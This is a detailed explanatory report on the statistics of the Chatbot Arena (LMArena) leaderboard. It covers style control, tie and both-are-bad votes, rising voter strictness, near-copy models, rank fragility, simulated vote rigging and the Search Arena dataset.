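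Political questions offer some indirect evidence. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes in the 140k set, with two answers each. Most answers presented several viewpoints, and only 6% took a side. In 81 battles with a winner, exactly one of the two answers took a side, and that answer won 54% of the time. With so few battles, the true figure could plausibly be from 44% to 65%, so voters may have had no preference or a fairly strong one.

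Even a clear result would not have shown much about flattery. Someone who asks whether Israel or Palestine is right might choose a one-sided answer because it matches their opinion, or because it at least answers the question. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to know what voters believed before they read the answers, and Arena's public data don't include this.

### What the default ranking adjusts for

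Style control is now part of the standard method for ranking general chat. In its FAQ, Arena describes style control as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model it uses for rankings, but doesn't mention sentiment control. A 2026 thread on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, suggests that visitors to Arena's website see the style-controlled ranking first. In the thread, *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that a model in the website's top ten was missing from the published data, and an Arena staff member updated the file.

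The style adjustment doesn't seem to need constant retuning. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers can check how much the adjustment affects a particular model's ranking.

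With the default adjustment, developers gain less from padding every answer than they did before August 2024. They can still raise a model's score with a warmer tone, or any other habit that voters find attractive, if it falls outside the four features the adjustment covers.

The same adjustment may not suit every kind of task. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently in Search Arena, so it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default there while it studied why.

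## What do tie and both-are-bad votes mean, and does their meaning change?

More than a third of the votes on Arena don't pick a winner. In the log that LMSYS released in August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were both-are-bad votes. In ehalit's thread *Human level representation?* on Hugging Face, a user quoted early leaderboard code that gave each model half a win for either kind of vote. But the two kinds of vote mean very different things to the voter. For example, a tenant who asked for an email to their landlord might vote for a tie if both drafts were good enough to send, and "both are bad" if neither was.

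### Relative and absolute verdicts

A decisive vote shows only that the voter preferred one answer to the other, while a both-are-bad vote judges the answers by an absolute standard. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk published by AI Engineer, Peter Gostev of Arena gives the example of two jokes, one of which may be less bad than the other but still not worth telling.

Chen and colleagues describe this with a simple threshold model. The voter sees quality q₁ in one answer and q₂ in the other, and has an acceptance level r. The voter rejects both answers if

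max(q₁, q₂) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the tenant would rate the two emails 6 and 4 out of 10. If the tenant is willing to send anything rated 5 or more, the first email wins. If the tenant wants at least a 7, the vote is "both are bad", although the first email is still better by the same amount. (The model leaves out ties, which need a second rule about how large a difference has to be before voters notice it.)

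Even with the same two models, the share of both-are-bad votes can therefore rise because voters raise their acceptance level, because they read more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, or because the answers get worse, for example when people ask harder questions.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model can't use this information, because its scores have no fixed zero. One participant in ehalit's thread suggested counting a both-are-bad vote as a win for human intelligence against both models. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, developed a statistical model from a similar idea. They imagine a "bad" model whose score is always zero. If the two real models score a and b, then

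P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

Voters should reject both answers 16% of the time when two models each score 1, and 6% of the time when each scores 2. Unlike in the ordinary scoring model, a higher score here means that voters find a model's answers acceptable more often. But the zero point moves if voters' standards change, so every model's score falls if voters become stricter.

### Does a draw show that two models are equally good?

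Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally strong. Under the Elo rules with K set to 32, a model that leads by 100 points has an expected score of 0.64. A draw gives it only 0.5, so it loses 32 × 0.14 = 4.5 points to its opponent. It loses these points even if the voter asked something both models would almost always get right, such as the capital of France.

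*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether updating ratings after draws improves them. The researchers replayed three public sets of battles in order: 106,000 from general chat, 24,000 from Search Arena and 30,000 about images. Before each battle, they used the current ratings to predict a win for one side or a draw, then updated the ratings with the actual vote. They did this for four rating systems, with and without updates after draws. As a control, they also skipped the same number of updates at random.

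| Rating system | Change in accuracy when draws don't update ratings | Change when random battles don't |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

Ignoring draws made the predictions slightly better, even though they still had to cover battles that ended in draws. Tang and colleagues put the relative gain at 1–3%, which is small in practice. For Bradley–Terry on the Search Arena data, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Arena fits all its votes together instead of updating scores one vote at a time, so the gain on its own leaderboard could differ.

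The researchers suspected that draws depend more on the prompt than on the models. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 general chat battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Battles on the easiest prompts were 1.37 times as likely as other battles to end in a draw, and battles on the most objective prompts were 1.35 times as likely. If 35% of other battles end in draws, for example, about 48% of battles on the easiest prompts do. Both results make sense, because almost any model can answer an easy question, and two correct answers to a factual question will often be the same.

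Draws make up 30–40% of each dataset, so they probably include both-are-bad votes as well as ties. Combining the two could hide part of the pattern, because easy prompts should produce more ties and hard prompts more both-are-bad votes.

Tang and colleagues also found that draws were about equally common whether two models' ratings were close or far apart, except that they were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a much stronger link between closeness and ties in Chatbot Arena votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among the closest of these pairs, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes.

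The two findings may be compatible. If evenly matched models tie 20% of the time, the Rao–Kupper model, with its threshold for naming a winner, predicts ties 18.5% of the time for models 100 points apart and 7% for models 400 points apart. A study of battles between fairly similar models would therefore show little effect, even if closeness did cause ties. Lee's data included many lopsided pairs. In half of them, the stronger model won more than 82% of the decisive votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 265 points.

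But closeness only partly explains ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper model to Arena's votes with a single tie threshold for all models. It predicted wins reasonably well but ties less accurately. A version whose threshold could vary from pair to pair matched both closely. Some pairs must therefore tie more or less often than their scores alone would predict, perhaps because related models give similar answers.

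A tie is thus some evidence that two models are close, but very weak evidence if the prompt was easy. Arena's ranking without ties shows that counting ties narrows the gaps between models but hardly changes the order near the top. Counting ties would shrink a model's lead more if it got more easy prompts than its rivals.

Lee calculates that counting ties as half wins raises the number of votes needed to detect one small lead from 186 to 300. The figure of 300 is too high because the calculation assumes that votes vary as much with ties as without them. A tie always counts as half, so it adds less random variation than a win or a loss. Allowing for this, about 236 votes would be enough, of which 186 would be decisive, the same number as without ties.

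### Did voters become stricter?

People often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes its developer has changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change. The models were either dated versions that developers offer as fixed, or open models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public and fixed. The researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result.

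For the same pair of models, the share of both-are-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Over the same period, the models on Arena improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. But voters also became harsher, which offset the improvement, so the share of all battles in which they rejected both answers barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

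Chen and colleagues then checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in both-are-bad votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
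| Pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only changes between one edit of the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| The same voters over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise. Adjusting for the kind of prompt barely changed the result, and the rise also appeared on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. But the log doesn't contain the prompts, and its tags may not distinguish a request for a 10-line program from one for a 200-line program. The closest thing to a fixed set of questions is the group of prompts that the log marks as recurring often. The rise there was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but the group has so few votes that this could be due to chance.

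The researchers also estimated how strongly unrecorded features of prompts would have to be related to the trend to explain the whole rise. The answer depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete list of features would explain. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain about 2%. If the complete list would explain 2.6%, the unrecorded features would need to be 36 times as strongly related to the trend as the recorded ones. If it would explain 10%, they would need to be 2.7 times as strongly related. Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to account for all of the rise, but they could account for some of it.

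A host can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by editing its hidden instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes, so the rise among models with stable answer lengths counts against this explanation. Edits to the voting page don't explain the rise either, since it continued during the periods between edits.

### Returning voters and newcomers

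The rise could also have come from a change in who was voting, such as sceptics replacing early enthusiasts, without any individual becoming stricter. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month, which made up 6% of identifiers but 29% of votes. Their both-are-bad share rose by 1.90 points a month. In 3,437 cases, the same identifier was used to vote on the same pair of models more than a month apart, and there the share rose by 2.30 points a month.

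People who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject both answers than people who first voted in 2023, even on their first recorded vote and with the same pair of models. The 2024 newcomers may have become used to better AI elsewhere before they came to Arena.

Seeing one excellent answer doesn't seem to make the next ones look worse. The strength of the models in a voter's previous battle had almost no effect on whether the voter chose "both are bad" in the next. If voters' standards rise with experience, they apparently rise gradually.

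The evidence from returning voters has two weaknesses. Voters are identified by network address, so a "returning voter" may be a different person. The log also includes only battles that ended in a vote. If people, including returning voters, gradually stopped voting when they were satisfied with an answer, the both-are-bad share would rise even if nobody's standards had changed.

The rise included a sudden jump on 7 August 2024, in the last week of the log, when the both-are-bad share on unchanged pairs went up by almost 9 points and the number of battles a day went from about 5,800 to 7,500. People's standards are unlikely to change that much overnight, so a sudden change in visitors or prompts is a better explanation. Without that week, the rise is 1.56 points a month.

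The study makes a good case that voters became harder to please, though the exact rate is less certain. In the data, 92% of the votes are from 2024, and half concerned pairs that had been in use for about two months or less. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The data also can't show whether voters wanted better answers or had become better at noticing mistakes. To test whether exposure to better AI is the cause, Chen and colleagues suggest showing some people strong models and others weak ones, then having everyone judge the same saved answers.

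### What this does to the ranking

As voters became stricter, they still favored the stronger model about as often. From January to August 2024, the both-are-bad share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes on unchanged pairs changed by 0.00 points a month. The margin of error allows for a total change of about 2 points either way. The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were few votes and few models, but was fairly steady from December 2023.

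The additional both-are-bad votes almost entirely replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties stayed the same. This shift can affect scores if both-are-bad votes count as half wins. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If 64% of all votes are decisive, it leads by about 75 points. If the decisive share falls to 54%, its lead shrinks to about 63 points, even though neither model has changed and the stronger one still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. The order stays the same, but a 75-point lead may not mean quite the same thing in one year as in another.

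The both-are-bad share is much less comparable over time. A company that tracked only this number for its own model would have concluded in 2024 that the model was getting worse. Training data has the same problem, because developers who combine 2023 and 2024 judgments of whether an answer is acceptable are mixing two standards.

### Correcting for stricter voters

Unchanged models can help measure how much voters' standards have shifted. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a chatbot's battles in January and 18% in June. If the rate for pairs of unchanged models rose by 8 points over the same months, the chatbot's June rate would be 10% by January's standard, which would mean its answers had improved even though its raw rate rose.

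Chen and colleagues tested this method on 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Before the correction, the both-are-bad share rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, close to the zero expected of an unchanged model. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

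The correction doesn't depend on what caused the shift. If prompts became harder for all models, the reference pairs would reflect that too. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that voters caused the shift. It works only if the shift is about the same for strong and weak models. That was roughly true in these data, where the rise was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third.

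Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference than unchanged models, because the questions would stay the same as well. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. A voter who rejected both emails would then still have to choose between them. They recommend publishing the corrected figures alongside the raw ones, since a change in votes may reflect real growth in people's needs rather than measurement error. For example, a tenant may now expect a chatbot to cite the local repair law correctly.

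### Since August 2024

The log that Chen and colleagues used ends in August 2024. Voters have since become much less likely to reject both answers, according to Gostev, who looked only at battles between the top 25 models. The both-are-bad share was about 17–20% before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It fell to about 12% after OpenAI released its first such model, o1, and was about 9% by early 2026.

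The improvement varied by subject. The both-are-bad share fell a long way from 25–27% in mathematics, and fell less in creative writing. On software prompts that Arena classifies as expert work, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell only slightly on expert prompts about medicine, finance and law.

Voters may have kept getting stricter despite these figures. The top 25 models of 2026 are far better than those of 2024, so the raw share could fall while standards rose, as long as the models improved faster. Gostev says that people's expectations and prompts have shifted over the years. If voters' rate of rejecting both answers from a pair of unchanged models had kept rising by 1.71 points a month, it would have gone from 20% in August 2024 to about 50% by early 2026. Arena would need recent votes on models from 2024 to check this, but it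 has retired many of those models from battles.

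## How well does one score per model hold up?

Arena's scores predict how often any model should beat any other. Voters have compared many pairs of models hundreds of times, so researchers can check these predictions against the actual votes.

### Luce's axiom and near-copies

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, under which the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's rule, the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, so the car and the two buses each get a third of the commuters. In reality, the bus passengers would split between the two buses, and half the commuters would still drive. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection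 in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music as his example.

Arena shows voters two answers at a time, so we can't learn from its votes how a third answer would divide them. But even in pairs, one score per model can poorly predict how near-copies do against each other. Two versions of one model might write the landlord almost the same email, except that the newer version gets the repair deadline right. Most voters who notice the deadline will choose the newer version, because there is little else to judge. An email from a different company's model would also differ in tone, length and layout. Voters' tastes in those vary, so the deadline would decide fewer votes. The newer version should therefore beat the older one more often than you'd expect from their results against other models.

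Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on the August 2024 battle log. They added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b)

The factor k was set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for related ones. A k above 1 means votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores predict. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

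| Relation between the models | Pairs | k, ties left out | 95% interval | k, ties as half wins | k in the 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Votes between two models are more decisive when the models are more closely related. The 2025 figures show a trend in the same direction, but they are much less precise because they come from the 140k preference set, which has about a thirteenth as many votes.

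For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models imply a win rate of 60.3%. Those rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points on Arena's scale. With so many votes, chance would typically move the observed win rate by only about half a percentage point.

One score per model works well for unrelated models. Bakshi and colleagues compared each pair's direct results with those implied by shared opponents, and the two agreed almost exactly for unrelated pairs. The multipliers for related pairs stayed above 1 when they looked only at English prompts, separated code from other prompts, or let every model's score change from week to week.

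The cause is less certain. In both the 2024 and 2025 data, similar wording in two models' answers predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. This fits the idea that voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. But related models also share habits that some voters like and others don't, such as frequent use of lists. Those disagreements would cancel out when related models are compared and blur comparisons with other models, producing the same pattern.

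Ties are also more common between versions of the same model (about 44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting ties as half wins moves the result closer to even and hides part of the effect, so the multipliers in the table are smaller when ties are included.

Correcting for all this barely changes the leaderboard. Scores move by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swap places. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, and a multiplier can widen the gap between two related models without reversing it.

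The error matters most to a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the old one. In simulations, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between the two versions are enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. With votes against other opponents, an error of 2.5 points remains however many the developer collects. A few hundred direct votes can therefore measure the improvement more accurately than thousands spread across the leaderboard.

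Statisticians can also estimate the relationships between language models from the votes. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli and colleagues divide the score gap between two models by a spread that can differ from pair to pair. The spread is small for models whose results tend to rise and fall together, so a given gap produces more one-sided votes. This could capture the effect of near-copies, but when Bakshi and colleagues tested this and other flexible methods on votes not used to fit them, the methods improved on plain Bradley–Terry by at most about 0.02%. Adding information about which companies and versions belong together worked better, but the gain was still only about 0.1% and came mostly from predicting ties.

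To test Luce's axiom with three options, the researchers replaced the human voters with four language models, which made 138,400 choices among two or three answers. In some of the three-answer choices, they swapped an unrelated answer for a near-copy of one of the others. This raised the odds of the models choosing the answer without a copy over the copied one by about 10%, as the bus example would suggest. Within individual prompts, the shift was only about 3% and could have been zero. Part of the overall effect probably arises because near-copies do well and badly on the same prompts, so they take wins from each other.

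### When voters want different things

The Bradley–Terry model also treats all votes as if they came from one typical voter. When voters disagree, the scores average their preferences in a way that resembles an old election rule.

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry fit puts options in the same order as the Borda count, provided there are unlimited votes and every pair meets equally often. The fit matches each model's predicted wins to its actual wins. If all models face the same opponents equally often, a model with a higher score has more predicted wins and therefore more actual wins, so the scores rank the models by average win rate.

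An average win rate depends on which opponents a model faces. Suppose model A writes short answers, while B and C write long ones, and C is a slightly worse version of B. Sixty percent of voters prefer short answers and rank the models A, B, C. The other 40% prefer long answers and rank them B, C, A.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
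| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Model A beats both B and C, but B has the higher average win rate because every voter prefers it to C. With equal votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B 53 points ahead of A. Without C, A would lead B by 70 points. C's entry reverses the ranking even though no voter changed their mind about A and B, and C's developer may have had no interest in either model.

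Even with unlimited votes, the order in the example with A, B and C depends on which models are competing. By contrast, the gain that Hays and colleagues measured from entering extra copies of a model comes from luck and fades as votes accumulate.

One competitor has much less influence among hundreds than among three. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this influence on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They ranked the models with and without each family, such as all the Claude models, and found that a family's presence could move other models by up to four places. Removing a family also removes many votes, which makes the remaining scores noisier. Some of the shifts were larger than those from removing the same number of votes at random, but others were not.

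Removing the most influential model can have a larger effect. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that, in a set of 57,477 votes, deleting one model and all its battles, about 6% of the total, moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places. Arena avoids sudden changes like this by keeping retired models' battles in the calculation, so a model's score continues to depend on which rivals were available when it was live. The match with the Borda count is also only approximate on Arena, because many pairs of models never met.

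### Who is missing from the top of the list?

Many people use a leaderboard to make a shortlist and then try the first few models themselves. The models that rank highest on average may be a poor choice for that shortlist.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses six models, a to f, to show how the same ranking can serve one population better than another. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. In the second, users fall into ten equal groups with different rankings. In both populations, the earlier letter wins 60% of the time in every pair, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f. A shortlist of the top three includes every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first it consists of the three models that 40% of users like least.

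The researchers borrow a test from the theory of committee elections. A top-k list is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to everything on the list by more than 1/k of users. For a list of three models, the limit is 33%. The first population's list fails because 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. Putting f on the list would fix this and still leave a there for the majority.

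They then simulated voters based on Arena's 140k preference set. They ranked the 20 highest-scoring models separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated voters whose preferences clustered around those rankings. When the voters in each cluster closely agreed, the ordinary ranking failed the test for the top four and top five models. When their preferences varied somewhat more, it failed only for the top five. When they varied a great deal, it never failed, because no large group wanted the same missing model.

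These results depend on treating each prompt category as a type of person. Someone who asks about both code and poetry belongs to two clusters, and a shortlist may serve them well even if it contains only one model they like for each task. The simulation therefore shows that Arena's ranking could leave out a sizeable group, but it doesn't identify a group of real users that the ranking leaves out.

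Haghtalab and colleagues propose building the ranking in rounds, with each round favouring users not satisfied by the models chosen so far. Their rankings passed the test at every length. But the method has to ask each user for several comparisons, chosen based on earlier answers. Arena's visitors often vote once and leave, and nobody can ask old voters new questions. The ranking would also mean something different, because a model might rank third by suiting people who dislike the first two, even if it loses most of its battles.

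Votes also don't show how much each voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its battles. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, so an arena could not fix this by changing its formula and would need voters to report how strongly they feel.

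### Can two votes change the leader?

A ranking can be fragile even when its scores describe the votes reasonably well. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to replace OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model.

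Testing every possible pair of votes would require fitting the scores more than a billion times, so the researchers use a standard approximation from the original fit to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They start with the closest models, remove the votes that contribute most, and refit the scores exactly to check that the order has changed. The refit confirms every reported change, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order. It takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

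In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had unexpectedly lost, once to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and once to a StripedHyena model ranked 45th. Unexpected results have a large effect because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted result. When a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the pull is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally rated model.

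Even so, one vote changes a score very little. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing such a defeat would raise the score by roughly 0.2 points, while the margin of error would be about 11 points either way. If two votes can reverse the order of the leaders, their scores must have been nearly equal.

Other datasets needed more changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversing and adding votes, and found that reversing votes was the most efficient way to change the leader.

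| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that change first place, Huang and colleagues | Reversals that change first place, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | 15 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 (0.09%) | 25 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | Not tested |
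| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | 3 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 46 |

The two studies don't always agree. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals to change the leader on Chatbot Arena and 179 on WebDev Arena, while the other study needed two and 18. Neither search is certain to find the smallest set, and the studies may have handled ties differently. Where both analysed the same ranking, the lower number is the better guide.

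Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is sturdier because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may help, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, with a clearer gap between first and second. The size of the lead probably matters more than the quality of the judging. The basketball ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's even though a game has a definite winner, so careless voters are hard to blame. Replacing human voters with an AI judge also made no consistent difference.

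### Why correct intervals don't prevent this

Confidence intervals account only for chance differences in which votes Arena collects. The two studies test what happens when someone removes the most influential votes after seeing the results. Tens of thousands of votes will always include a few unexpected defeats, and removing only the ones that hurt a particular model will always help it.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes barely affected the order of the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena set, while 30 carefully chosen reversals changed the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models.

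Huang and colleagues also used a stricter definition of a change, in which the lower model has to rise until its whole confidence interval lies above its rival's. This took about 13 times as many removals on average. Swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena took two removals by the ordinary definition and 19 by the strict one. On WebDev Arena, a similar swap between 12th and 13th place went from three removals to 342. Confidence intervals therefore protect against reading too much into a few votes, though how much they protect varies a lot. The researchers also found arenas in which one model was the only leader even after allowing for the intervals, but lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

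When two nearly equal models swap ranks, it matters little to someone choosing between them, because a leader that is 0.3 points ahead should win only 50.04% of decisive votes against the runner-up. The swap matters more to a company that wants to advertise first place. Chatbot Arena's two leaders were versions of the same model, and direct votes between them would have been better evidence for ranking them than their results against Vicuna.

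The search can still help an arena's operator find the votes worth reading. Huang and colleagues gave the two influential conversations to GPT-5.1, which classified both choices as unlike what a typical user would prefer. An operator could check whether such votes came from a misclick, an unusual need or someone trying to influence the ranking. The researchers also recommend asking voters how confident they are, so that hesitant choices count for less.

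### Deliberate manipulation

A company could benefit substantially from a higher rank, and several research groups have estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to move a model up. All of them used copies of public data rather than the live site.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers at Google and four universities worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to simulate vote manipulation, using about 1.7 million real votes. Moving each of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 added votes, and fewer than 1,000 in six of the eight cases. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom, which had received fewer votes, needed about 30% as many added votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min and colleagues ran a simulation of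 similar size and also found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

Fleisig and colleagues used the smaller set of 100,000 votes. Adding as many as 10,000 votes raised some models by up to 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

By that rule, a small move on Text Arena, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, would take between a few thousand and nearly 200,000 votes. The number depends heavily on how close the neighbouring scores are and how many votes each model already has. A small move would be easier to produce in Arena's smaller sections.

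Each estimate assumes that the manipulator can usually tell which model wrote an answer, despite the hidden names, and that the platform accepts every vote. In the study with Arena's developers, moving a model one place among the top five required between 10,000 and 196,000 battles, including many in which the chosen model didn't appear. An operator could notice that much activity, even if the number of votes is small.

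When the study appeared in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious voters, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The researchers judge these defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack, since a well-funded group could always pay real people to vote. They estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, but Chatbot Arena has never operated without any.

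Some defences also burden honest users. Requiring a login may change who takes part and what they are willing to ask. Checks that compare each person's votes with the usual pattern work less well against a manipulator who mostly behaves like everyone else, and they could wrongly flag an honest voter with unusual tastes. If 40% of people really prefer long answers, their votes are part of what the ranking should measure. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would make some manipulators easier to catch, but it would give every reader a less accurate leaderboard.

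Fleisig and colleagues found that entering additional models could also raise another model by up to 15 places, for the same reason that C helped B overtake A. When they gave more weight to wins by strong models in the Bradley–Terry fit, the largest gain fell to eight places, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 places to 2.8. Submitting many prompts on a subject that suits one model can raise its rank too, even if every vote is sincere. Giving each group of prompts a fixed weight would limit this effect.

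Chatbot Arena stated in the 2025 study that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is reassuring only to the extent that its checks would have caught a careful attempt. The simulations can't show whether they would have, because they leave out the filters a real vote has to pass, and researchers have good ethical reasons not to test those filters on the live ranking. Arena could help by reporting how many votes it rejects as suspicious each month and how many planted votes its own staff get past the checks.

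## What do voters reward when models search the web?

Voters in general chat often overlook factual errors, partly because checking facts takes effort. Search Arena should make checking easier because its models link to the web pages they use. A tenant who asks how long a landlord has to fix a boiler, for example, usually gets a link beside the deadline.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines what people asked on the platform of the same name and which answers they preferred. The researchers were all at Berkeley, including Angelopoulos, who is now Arena's chief executive. The paper was published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

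### The dataset

Search Arena opened on 18 March 2025 as a separate tab of Chatbot Arena. In seven weeks it collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users. The 13 models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and several differed only in their search settings.

Judging by their IP addresses, the users came from 136 countries, with 19% in the United States, 10% in Russia and about 6% each in Germany and China. English made up 58% of the prompts, Russian 12% and Chinese 7%.

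During those weeks the platform hosted no unreleased models and gave no developer early access to the data, so two of the main complaints about Text Arena don't apply. But nearly half the conversations ended without a vote, and every user in the data had chosen to open a search tab.

### What people ask

Three of the researchers described 100 English prompts in their own words, then merged their descriptions into nine intent categories.

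| Intent category | What the user wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lookup | One precise fact | When the Mona Lisa was painted |
| Information synthesis | Facts combined from several sources | The key functions of the US Congress |
| Analysis | A reasoned judgment | The pros and cons of nuclear energy |
| Recommendation | A suggestion that fits their needs | A laptop for machine learning under $1,500 |
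| Explanation | To understand something | Why the Roman Empire fell |
| Guidance | Steps for doing something | How to renew a passport online |
| Creative generation | Original writing | A funny poem about SpongeBob |
| Text processing | A summary, translation or rewrite | A paragraph translated from Spanish |
| Other | Unclear | The single word "pizza" |

The researchers measured agreement between labellers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When they labelled another set of 100 prompts, their kappa was 0.65 for the main category and 0.79 when second choices also counted. GPT-4.1 then labelled the whole dataset for about $20. On 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese, its kappa with human labels was 0.81, again counting second choices. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though people often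 disagreed about a prompt's main category.

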